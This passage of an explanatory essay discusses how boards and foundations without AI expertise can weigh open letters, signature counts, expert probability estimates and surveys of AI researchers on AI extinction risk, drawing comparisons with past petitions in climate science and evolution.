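# How organizations without AI expertise should weigh divided expert opinion on AI risk

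## Why divided expert opinion is hard for an outside organization to use

The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) range from fraud and lost jobs to, in the view of some researchers, human extinction. Researchers with comparable credentials disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. Boards, foundations, regulators, insurers and professional bodies still have to take positions that depend on that likelihood, and most employ nobody who could check a specialist's argument. They have to rely on the statements specialists sign, their survey answers and their public remarks, and decide what each one is evidence of.

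The board of a charitable foundation might meet in December 2026 to decide whether to spend money on the risks of advanced AI, with three documents to consider. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond human control, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, as the one thing that worried them most, and 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, publicly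 puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%.

A trustee who relies on the letter will want to fund research on how a slowdown could work. The survey results suggest spending to counter malicious use and misinformation, which far more respondents named. If Hubinger is right, most of the foundation's current work looks minor by comparison.

The documents do not strictly contradict one another. The 3% is a share of people, and it doesn't measure how probable those people, or the other 97%, think extinction is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers for the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. A researcher can give that answer and still worry most about misinformation. The board therefore has to work out what each document contains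 before it can ask which one to believe.

### Four forms of expert opinion

Outsiders learn of expert opinion through signed collective statements, survey answers, statements by individuals, and panel reports. Each of these leaves out part of what the experts think.

A signature shows that someone accepted a text, but not how strongly or why. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which many of the best-known figures in AI signed in 2023, is a single sentence stating that reducing that risk "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who put the probability of extinction at 1% could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at 50%. The comments that some signatories attached to the letter *Pacing the Frontier* show how much their views differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while Laura Weidinger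 of Google wrote that if AI really will be as transformational as electricity, society should be deliberate about introducing it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to a policy advocate who had spoken to many of the signatories, they did not want a pause, though an outsider might read the letter as a demand to stop. By September, Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,300 names, which shows an outside organization that more people accept the text, but not what they believe.

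Surveys reach people who would never sign an open letter, but the wording of the questions limits what respondents can express. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, and 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. As they concede, a respondent might have meant that the scenario is likely, that it would be disastrous, or both, and the answers don't distinguish between these. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities instead, because they think it credits researchers with privileged access to the future and hides their uncertainty. That objection is fair, but their own question is also limiting, since it records only each respondent's greatest worry. In both surveys, a large majority of the people invited did not reply.

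Individual experts could state their views precisely but seldom do. A usable estimate needs an event, a time limit and a statement of its assumptions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports several recent estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. To use the second figure, an organization would need its own probability that neither happens, and an estimate of the risk if one does. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, gave no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".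 Averaging such statements would be meaningless because they differ in the events, periods and assumptions they cover.

Even careful readers can mistake different claims for similar ones. Fortune described a 10% median from a 2022 survey as close to Hubinger's figure. But Hubinger's claim is much stronger because it was about extinction within ten years, while the survey question had no time limit and covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction.

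Panels define their terms more carefully, but people who read only the headline miss the definitions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing a summary of the group's. Its 272 participants rated the probability and the severity of 24 risks separately. They judged that, if business continues as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. However, "catastrophic" includes any harm above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack with losses that large would qualify even if it came nowhere near ending humanity. A group figure also doesn't show how much the members disagreed, and it depends on who chose them. Expert claims can also differ because they cover different periods. The 2026 International AI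 Safety Report, as summarized in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Hubinger's estimate concerns the systems of the next ten years, so both could be right.

### From an opinion to a probability

Hubinger's figure is a credence, a degree of belief in a claim expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Nobody measured it the way an engineer measures the failure rate of a valve. One test of credences is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. About 20% of the claims to which a well-calibrated person gives 20% turn out to be true. A weather forecaster can demonstrate calibration within a year, but nobody can demonstrate it for human extinction, which happens at most once and would leave nobody to check the forecast. An expert can offer at most a record on other questions. Calibration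 is also not enough to make a forecast useful. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 30% of days and says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

Deference means moving one's credence toward an expert's because the expert holds it, without checking the expert's reasons. It comes in degrees. In *Experts*, Grundmann describes the extreme case, in which a layperson accepts an authority's judgments regardless of any other reasons the layperson has. Grundmann also notes the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's rival view that experts are advisers whose word is weighty evidence. When two authorities disagree, a layperson following the extreme policy would have to believe a contradiction. The foundation's board therefore has to at least begin by treating its experts as advisers.

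Bayes' rule states how much a piece of evidence should move a credence. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are those the board held before it heard the expert, and the posterior odds are those it should hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the board gives a claim about AI a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. An expert then endorses the claim, and the board thinks this endorsement is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false (60% against 20%, say). Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 3 gives posterior odds of 1/3, which is a probability of 25%.

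Under this rule, an expert's confidence, fame and eloquence matter only to the extent that they affect the likelihood ratio. If an expert would have made the same claim whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and the board should not change its estimate. Axios reports that critics called Hubinger's post "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's public share sale, in effect alleging that Hubinger would have written it either way. The charge should be taken seriously, but it cannot explain why people outside the company, such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, had voiced similar estimates for years.

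The likelihood ratio also depends on how the board came to hear the opinion, because of selection effects, which are distortions caused by how the observed opinions were selected. Suppose each of 1,000 researchers will independently issue a public warning with probability 3% if a danger is real and 1% if it is not. A warning from one researcher, picked in advance, has a likelihood ratio of 3. But the chance that at least one of the thousand issues a warning exceeds 99.99% in either case, so learning only that "an expert has warned" gives the board almost no evidence about the danger. The number of warnings would be informative, since there would be about 30 on average if the danger is real and 10 if it is not, but the board could interpret that number only if it knew how many researchers there were and how often they warn.

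Real groups are also self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer from an audience at Harvard University, before the event began, was in the 40–60% band. The question was adapted from one that Grace and colleagues had put to AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%. Differences in wording, answer format and date account for some of this gap, but people who choose to spend an evening hearing about extinction are not a random sample of any population.

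### Probability, value and policy

Public statements about AI risk tend to mix a claim about how probable a harm is, a judgment of how bad it would be, and a call for a policy. *Pacing the Frontier* moves from a "real risk" to a request for government action within a few sentences. People can agree on any one of these and disagree about the others, and expertise in machine learning won't settle some of these disagreements. For example, two trustees who both put the probability of extinction at 2% may disagree about whether it would be worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because only one of them also counts the generations who would never be born.

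Choosing a policy also raises questions about costs and side effects. When Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, about 35% chose a slower rate and 38% a faster one. A median estimate of 5% for extinction-level outcomes evidently does not determine which policy to choose.

The same gap appears in the dispute over an open letter of October 2026, in which 400 scientists called for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, did not sign and that he blames recent security incidents on engineering failures rather than on any existential danger. Somebody who accepted LeCun's diagnosis could still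 want containment standards, since standards are a common remedy for bad engineering. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that existing EU law already covers the risk of rogue systems, but computer scientists have no special authority on whether a law is adequate.

### Which experts, and which of two

Grundmann remarks that expertise always belongs to a domain, and estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe requires expertise from several. People who build models know best what the next systems may be able to do. Safety researchers study whether such systems would evade human control. People who study institutions address whether companies and governments would notice in time and act. Combining all this into a sensible probability is a separate skill, which forecasters practise.

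Judging AI risk takes several skills, and few people have more than two of them. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Grace and colleagues warn that the AI researchers they surveyed may lack both forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors. Many safety researchers presumably chose the subject because they already thought the danger was serious. This is another selection effect, so an outside organization can't simply treat them as the real experts. A professorship, a prize or a senior post in a laboratory is evidence of only one part of the expertise needed.

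When a board finds two people who both seem qualified but disagree, it faces a problem that Goldman (2001) describes in *Experts*. A novice hears two putative experts make incompatible claims, and either has no opinions in the field or does not trust those opinions enough to judge the experts by them. Much of the support each expert offers is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true or how well it supports the conclusion. Goldman asks whether the novice can still be justified in trusting one expert more than the other. Jurors face a similar problem with eyewitnesses, but they can at least find out who was at the scene, whereas no one has observed a future catastrophe. Reputation does not solve the problem, because Goldman distinguishes being an expert from being widely thought one. In this dispute, reputation also fails to favor one side, since Hinton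 and LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Goldman thinks the novice's position is difficult but not hopeless, and lists five sources of evidence that may help.

### Why an organization's position is harder than a person's

Goldman's novice is one person, who can weigh the evidence and stop at a private credence, but a board has several members who may disagree. If five trustees hold credences of 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40% in the same claim, their median is 5% and their mean is 13.6%. Until they adopt a rule for combining their credences, there is no fact about what the board believes. They may also vote unanimously for a grant for conflicting reasons.

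An organization must give reasons, too. A private reader may trust Hinton because of the impression he made in an interview, but a regulator that gave only that reason would soon lose in court. Courts have had to make rules for the same difficulty. Goldman recounts that from 1923 to 1993 the governing American test admitted scientific testimony only if its basis had "gained general acceptance" in its field, and that the Supreme Court then made general acceptance one of four criteria, along with peer review. A board could defend a rule like that in its minutes. But no estimate of the probability of extinction is generally accepted, so the older test would exclude them all. A judge can exclude testimony and let the trial go on, but the foundation still has to decide how to spend its money, including whether to spend any on AI.

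Finally, people lobby organizations. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, whose companies would be subject to any resulting measures. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism toward anyone who assesses a technology while holding a political or financial stake in it, which applies to employees who reassure as much as to those who warn. Advocates outside the companies also have stakes, in grants and legislation. All of them choose which experts to present to the board, knowing what it is about to decide. In a field with many thousands of researchers, an advocate on either side can find ten distinguished names, whichever side is right.

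## What signatures on an open letter show

Open letters about AI carry hundreds or thousands of names, and a board may feel that it cannot ignore so many specialists. How much the names should change the board's view depends on how many specialists could have signed and how each name was added.

### How an opinion becomes a signature

People usually sign an open letter only after someone asks them to. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published a letter, now known as the pause letter, calling for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organizations. The other signatories learned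 of the letter only when someone asked them to sign.

Organizers approach people who seem likely to agree and whose names will impress, so the length of a list partly reflects how many contacts the organizers have. A copy of the list for *Pacing the Frontier*, made on the day the letter was released in July 2026, already contains 1,134 names. Five days later, after newspapers had covered the letter, the total was 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Most signatories had presumably heard about the letter from a colleague before it was public.

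People asked to sign a letter must agree with enough of its text, and organizers can make that easier by changing the wording. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, faulted the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reports that two months later he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. That statement also lacks nuance, but it doesn't mention a pause. OpenAI later helped shape the language of *Pacing the Frontier*, according to a remark by Altman reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

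In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post supporting that letter, Zvi Mowshowitz explains why its wording attracted so many people. The letter asks for preparations instead of an immediate slowdown, uses "pace" where earlier campaigners used "pause", and does not spell out the threat to human survival. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks the letter is too soft, complained that readers will take its phrase "emerging risks" to mean today's security breaches, while some signatories mean human extinction. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and defends the choice. Vaguer wording attracts more signatures, but outsiders can then infer less from each one about what the signatory believes.

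Signing can also be risky. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of AI companies wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". Only thirteen people signed, six of them anonymously. The employees who signed in July 2026 took a smaller risk, since OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. At a company whose leaders have signed, some employees may sign to look loyal, which would inflate the count.

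The organizers of an open letter decide which names to print. When the pause letter leaked before its release, pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. The Future of Life Institute now confirms email addresses, removes duplicates and has a member of staff review each name. It labels signatories "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have declared their support in public. For the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety had signatories confirm a work address and printed only those it considered prominent enough. This kind of selection makes the supporters of a statement look more eminent than they are as a group. A commenter in the online discussion *Statement on AI Extinction* also complained that the organizers had stopped adding names before the announcement, so even a famous researcher who signed would not be listed.

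### From the number of names to the share who agree

A simple formula connects a list to the opinion behind it:

k = N × f × s

Here k is the number of signatures from a field, N is the number of people in the field, f is the share of them who agree with the text, and s is the share of those who agree whose names appear on the letter. So s covers every factor other than agreement that affects whether a person's name appears. Suppose half of those who agree hear about the letter in time, a quarter of these are willing to sign in public, and the organizers print 80% of the names they receive. Then s is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 10%.

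An open letter with 500 signatures from a field of 20,000 has been signed by 2.5% of the field. If everyone who agrees signed, 2.5% is also the share that agrees. If only a tenth of those who agree signed, the share is 25%, and if a twentieth did, it is 50%. The list alone therefore doesn't show whether the opinion is fringe or held by half the field. A campaigner who announces that "500 experts warn" invites readers to imagine that many more agree than signed, and a critic who replies that 97.5% of the field did not sign assumes that everyone who agrees signed, but neither has measured what share did.

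Mowshowitz quotes figures on *Pacing the Frontier* that Andrew Trask compiled on the evening of its release, using LinkedIn for the number of staff. By this count, 546 of Anthropic's 5,567 employees had signed (9.8%), as had 350 of OpenAI's 10,473 (3.3%) and 199 people at Google (equal to 1.9% of the 10,219 staff at its AI division, DeepMind). The threefold gap between Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't show that Anthropic's employees are three times as worried, because the same gap would appear if the two workforces agreed equally and Anthropic's people were three times as likely to hear of the letter or feel safe signing it. Half of Anthropic's staff could support the text if only about one supporter in five signed.

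The denominators are rough, too. They include salespeople and recruiters, some of whom also signed, so the list is not limited to AI researchers. Google's percentage is probably too high for DeepMind, because some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind.

If the names are genuine and the signatories accept what they signed, the share of experts who hold the view is at least the number who signed divided by the total number of experts. This minimum is usually small, and who signed is more useful evidence. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One such name is enough to refute the claim that no serious AI scientist worries about AI causing human extinction. The statement's declared purpose is roughly this, to create "common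 knowledge" that a growing number of experts share the concern. The July 2026 list does the same for the view that AI development might need to slow down. A board can't dismiss that view as an outsiders' misunderstanding, because people who build the most advanced systems at competing companies hold it, though the list doesn't establish how many of their colleagues agree.

### Four letters compared

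The four best-known letters differ in what they commit a signatory to, and in who was able to sign.

| Letter | What a signatory accepts | Who signed | Checks on names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Companies should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Over 50,000 people within two months, including Elon Musk, Bengio and Russell | Poor at first, when false names got through; stricter later |
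| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies, with academics and public figures | Confirmation from a work address; organizers chose which names to print |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | 134,015 people, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon | Email confirmation, filters and staff review; extra checks for some |
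| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government should support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development | 1,324 employees of AI companies by early August, many of them anonymous | Described as verified, by an unstated method |

The extinction statement says how high a priority the risk of extinction from AI should be, but it doesn't ask anyone in particular to act. *Pacing the Frontier* makes a specific request of one government and doesn't use the word "extinction". A person could consistently sign either one and refuse the other, so a board should not treat the second list of signatories as an update of the first.

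The superintelligence statement makes the strongest demand and has by far the most signatures, but the number of signatures is almost no evidence of what experts think because anyone could sign. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes the signatories as scientists and other public figures, and the organizers presented this breadth as a strength. In their press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, goes further and states that "experts want to ban it". The list shows that some experts do, but not that experts in general do, which is how most readers will understand his statement.

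The Center for AI Safety helps the reader more by labelling each signatory of the extinction statement as either an AI scientist or an "other notable figure". The second group includes Bill Gates, Sam Altman and a member of Congress. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) mentions 1,273 "verified signatories" for *Pacing the Frontier* but doesn't explain how they were verified.

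Adding the lists together would also be a mistake, because some people, including Hinton and Bengio, appear on more than one. CMS (2026) describes another letter, "We Must Act Now", in which more than 200 economists, AI researchers and others warned in July 2026 about the economic effects of AI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark signed it, and two weeks later his name was also on *Pacing the Frontier*.

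### What the signatories of the pause letter believed

The formula treats signing as proof of agreement. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), checked whether it was in *Why They're Worried*. They emailed the first hundred signatories of the pause letter who had public email addresses, and nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. The 143 emails requested a half-hour interview and offered a short form for people who had no time to talk. Thirty-seven people contributed, 21 of them through interviews.

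Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some did not think a pause was the right step. Most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. Benjamin Rosman, a professor in Johannesburg, said that a signatory weighs up such a document and that, in his case, "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

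The signatories who were interviewed had signed mostly to get attention from developers, regulators or the public. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. The interviewees worried largely about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies, but some feared extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of it would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems. All of them believed that companies were developing AI too fast.

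The study is small, and Struckman and Kupiec admit to "unabashed sampling bias". Three quarters of the people they wrote to did not contribute. Signatories with reservations may have been more willing to explain themselves than those who simply agreed, so the interviews may exaggerate the doubts. The paper also describes most of its findings with words like "many" and "few" instead of counts. Still, the interviewees were early signatories, whose names gave the letter much of its authority, and even a few signatories like Vardi are enough to show that a signature is poor evidence that the signer believes any particular sentence.

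The formula needs another term to allow for this. Let e be the share of people who do not hold the view in question but sign anyway:

k = N × [f × s + (1 − f) × e]

Suppose 10% of the 20,000 people in a field believe extinction is a serious possibility. If 10% of them sign the letter, and 1% of everyone else signs for some other reason, the believers contribute 200 signatures and the others 180. Journalists cite the list as evidence that experts hold this belief, but nearly half of the signatories would not hold it.

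The comments on *Pacing the Frontier* are similarly mixed. Its signatories include Evan Hubinger and Marcus Williams, whose estimates of extinction risk are high. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, also signed and wrote that "the most likely outcomes are good". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that slowing AI development could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one.

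People can even sign the same text for opposite reasons. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to gain money and power, appeared the day before the company's public share sale in November 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the Center for AI Safety led the effort and that more than 1,000 people have signed. The signatories include Soares, who believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed such fears, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up. The statement attributes to Anthropic the warning that AI could escape human control, so someone who considers the warning nonsense can still sign honestly.

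Organizers can also use an expert's authority without a signature, by citing the expert's work. The pause letter cited research, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported in March 2023 that four of the researchers cited had objected. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, complained that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. In a joint statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, Mitchell and three co-authors agreed that it was "time to act", but against exploitative companies and not "imaginary 'powerful digital minds'". Tegmark replied that citing a paper implies its authors' support only for the sentence to which the citation is attached, which is the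 normal convention in academic writing. A trustee is unlikely to know this convention, and might see a famous paper in a petition's footnotes and count its authors among the supporters.

### Petitions in other sciences

Campaigners collected scientists' signatures on other questions before AI, and the evidence on some of those questions is now much clearer.

In 1998 the chemist Arthur Robinson launched the Oregon Petition, which urged the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and denied that there was convincing evidence of catastrophic warming. It gathered more than 31,000 names. Anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific subject could sign. More than ten million people in the United States qualified, so about 0.3% of those eligible signed. By the organizers' own count, 39 of the signatories were climatologists. Many had received the petition by mail with an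 article laid out to resemble a paper from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy publicly disowned the mailing.

In 2001 *Scientific American* tested the list by contacting people on it. Its reporters drew a random sample of 30 from the roughly 1,400 signatories who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related field, and identified 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, six said they would no longer sign it, three did not remember it, one had died and five did not answer. The magazine estimated that about 200 climate researchers supported the petition, a real group but a small part of the field. A foundation could do the same with an AI letter in a week.

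The Discovery Institute, which promotes the idea that an intelligent designer shaped life, began circulating "A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism" in 2001. More than 1,000 people with doctorates have signed it. Its signatories say they doubt that "random mutation and natural selection" can account for the complexity of life. A biologist who thinks other evolutionary processes also matter could accept that without doubting evolution. When the *New York Times* examined the list in 2006, it found that 128 of the 514 signatories were biologists.

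The National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution, answered a petition from scientists who doubt evolution with a parody called Project Steve. Named in honor of the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, it collects signatures in support of evolution only from scientists called Steve, Stephanie or another variant of the name. About 1% of Americans have such a name. The list has more than 1,400 signatures, so if Steves are typical, a petition open to all scientists with similar publicity would have attracted about 140,000. Like an ordinary petition, Project Steve doesn't reveal what share of scientists accept evolution. But it does give a sense of scale, since the Steves alone outnumber the signatories of the opposing petition.

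Two open letters from the Covid-19 pandemic are harder to tell apart by their signatories. In October 2020 three professors, from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed protecting the vulnerable while everyone else resumed normal life. Ten days later other scientists replied in *The Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum, which called that approach a dangerous fallacy. Thousands of scientists and doctors signed each letter. The declaration's website also accepted a fake signature from "Dr Johnny Bananas", but that has no bearing on whether the genuine signatories were right. In 2022 John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist who had criticized lockdowns, compared the citation records of the leading signatories and found many highly cited scientists on both sides. Counting eminent names would therefore have given a government little help in choosing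 between the two positions.

Comparing credentials was more informative in climate science. *Expert credibility in climate change* (Anderegg et al., 2010) covered 1,372 researchers who had written scientific assessments or signed public statements on either side. It classed 903 as convinced that human activity had caused most of the recent warming and 472 as unconvinced, with three people in both groups. About 80% of the unconvinced had published fewer than 20 papers on climate, compared with about 10% of the convinced. Of the 100 researchers with the most climate publications, 97 were convinced.

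Critics replied that journals may favor the majority view, which would lower the minority's publication counts. The sample also left out researchers who had neither signed a statement nor worked on an assessment. Both objections are fair, but editors would have to be extremely biased to produce a gap that large.

The same test would be less decisive for AI, because papers on machine learning are evidence of only part of the expertise needed, while papers on climate are a reasonable sign of knowledge about the climate. The most eminent people are also divided over AI, as they were over Covid.

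### Costly signatures and silence

Defenders of open letters sometimes reply, with good reason, that the number of names matters less than what the signatories risked. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, half of whom firmly believe that its work is dangerous. If signing carries no risk, perhaps 40% of the believers sign, along with 20% of the others, who want to please a colleague. A third of the 300 signatories then don't hold the belief. If signing could end a career, perhaps only 4% of the believers and 0.2% of the others sign, so 20 of the 21 signatories are believers. Believers were twice as likely as the others to sign in the first case and 20 times as likely in the second, which makes each signature in the second case stronger evidence that the signatory holds the belief.

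The thirteen signatures on *A Right to Warn* may tell a board more about what the signatories believe than several hundred on a letter that the signers' employers had endorsed. One of the thirteen, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. He expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth, so his refusal is hard to explain as marketing. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take the shares.

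Signing an open letter at personal risk is evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. A biologist who signs the "Dissent from Darwinism" may also risk a career, and that is no reason to doubt evolution. A risky signature is evidence about whether AI is dangerous only if the signatory's conviction depends on the facts, which takes knowledge and judgment as well as courage. Risk also affects who signs. A retired professor or a wealthy former employee can speak out when a junior researcher on a work visa cannot, so a short list of signatories over-represents people with little to lose.

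A board can usually infer very little about a researcher's views from a missing signature, unless signing was easy and expected. Suppose the board thinks there is a 25% chance that a researcher agrees with a letter. If a tenth of those who agree sign it and nobody else does, learning that the researcher did not sign lowers the estimate only to about 23%. If nine in ten of those who agree sign, the estimate falls to about 3%.

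Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic did not sign the pause letter, but all three later signed the extinction statement, at the end of May 2023. Their absence from the first letter was therefore poor evidence that they did not think AI could be catastrophic. Companies' absences are just as ambiguous. In July 2026 Anthropic did not join other firms in a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison notes that Anthropic published its own position three days later, denying that it had ever advocated a ban on such models and warning about their misuse.

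An expert who didn't sign a letter may never have received the invitation, may dislike petitions, or may share the letter's concern but disagree with its proposed remedy. Yann LeCun's refusal to sign the containment letter of October 2026 is informative because he explained it. If a non-signer's opinion matters to a decision, the organization can write and ask. Struckman and Kupiec, who were students working on a course paper, got answers from about a quarter of the people they emailed.

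## What surveys of AI researchers show

The organizers of a survey can ask thousands of experts the same questions. They choose whom to invite from a list, called the sampling frame, so they know how many researchers had the chance to answer, which the organizers of an open letter rarely know. Surveys also reach researchers who think AI risk is overblown, whom people collecting signatures for a warning would have little reason to contact. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers how far other people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

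Most people invited to take a survey don't respond, and those who do may answer very differently when a question is reworded. Both problems affect how a board should read the two largest surveys of AI researchers, which seem at first to reach opposite conclusions.

### What 2,778 researchers answered

Grace and colleagues sent out their survey in October 2023, but the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* did not publish the results until October 2025. They identified about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 1,607 of those addresses did not work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The survey took about 16 minutes, and each respondent could claim $50.

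Every respondent got a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that it will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. 58% of respondents gave it at least 5%.

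Each respondent also received, at random, one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" ("extinction-level outcome" in the table).

| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction-level outcome from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
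| Extinction-level outcome because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction-level outcome from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause an extinction-level outcome, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways combined. Respondents nevertheless gave it higher probabilities. Among those asked about any cause, 47% chose 10% or more, compared with 51% of those asked about loss of control. Different people answered the two questions, and a gap that small could be chance. But because people like to answer in round numbers, it was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. A trustee who sees a median double between surveys should check how the whole spread of answers moved before concluding that the experts have changed their minds.

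The mean doesn't jump in this way, but a minority of very high answers can pull it up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 16.2% on the question with no stated cause or time limit, more than three times the median.

Journalists could write opposite headlines from the same survey answers. While 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave extremely good ones at least a 5% chance. Seniority made little difference. Among respondents with more than 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, as did 48% of those who had spent 20 years or more in their current field.

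Some of the questions are closer to the decisions a foundation faces. About 70% of respondents thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it does. Grace and colleagues also described Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may deliver exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

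### Why so few named existential risk

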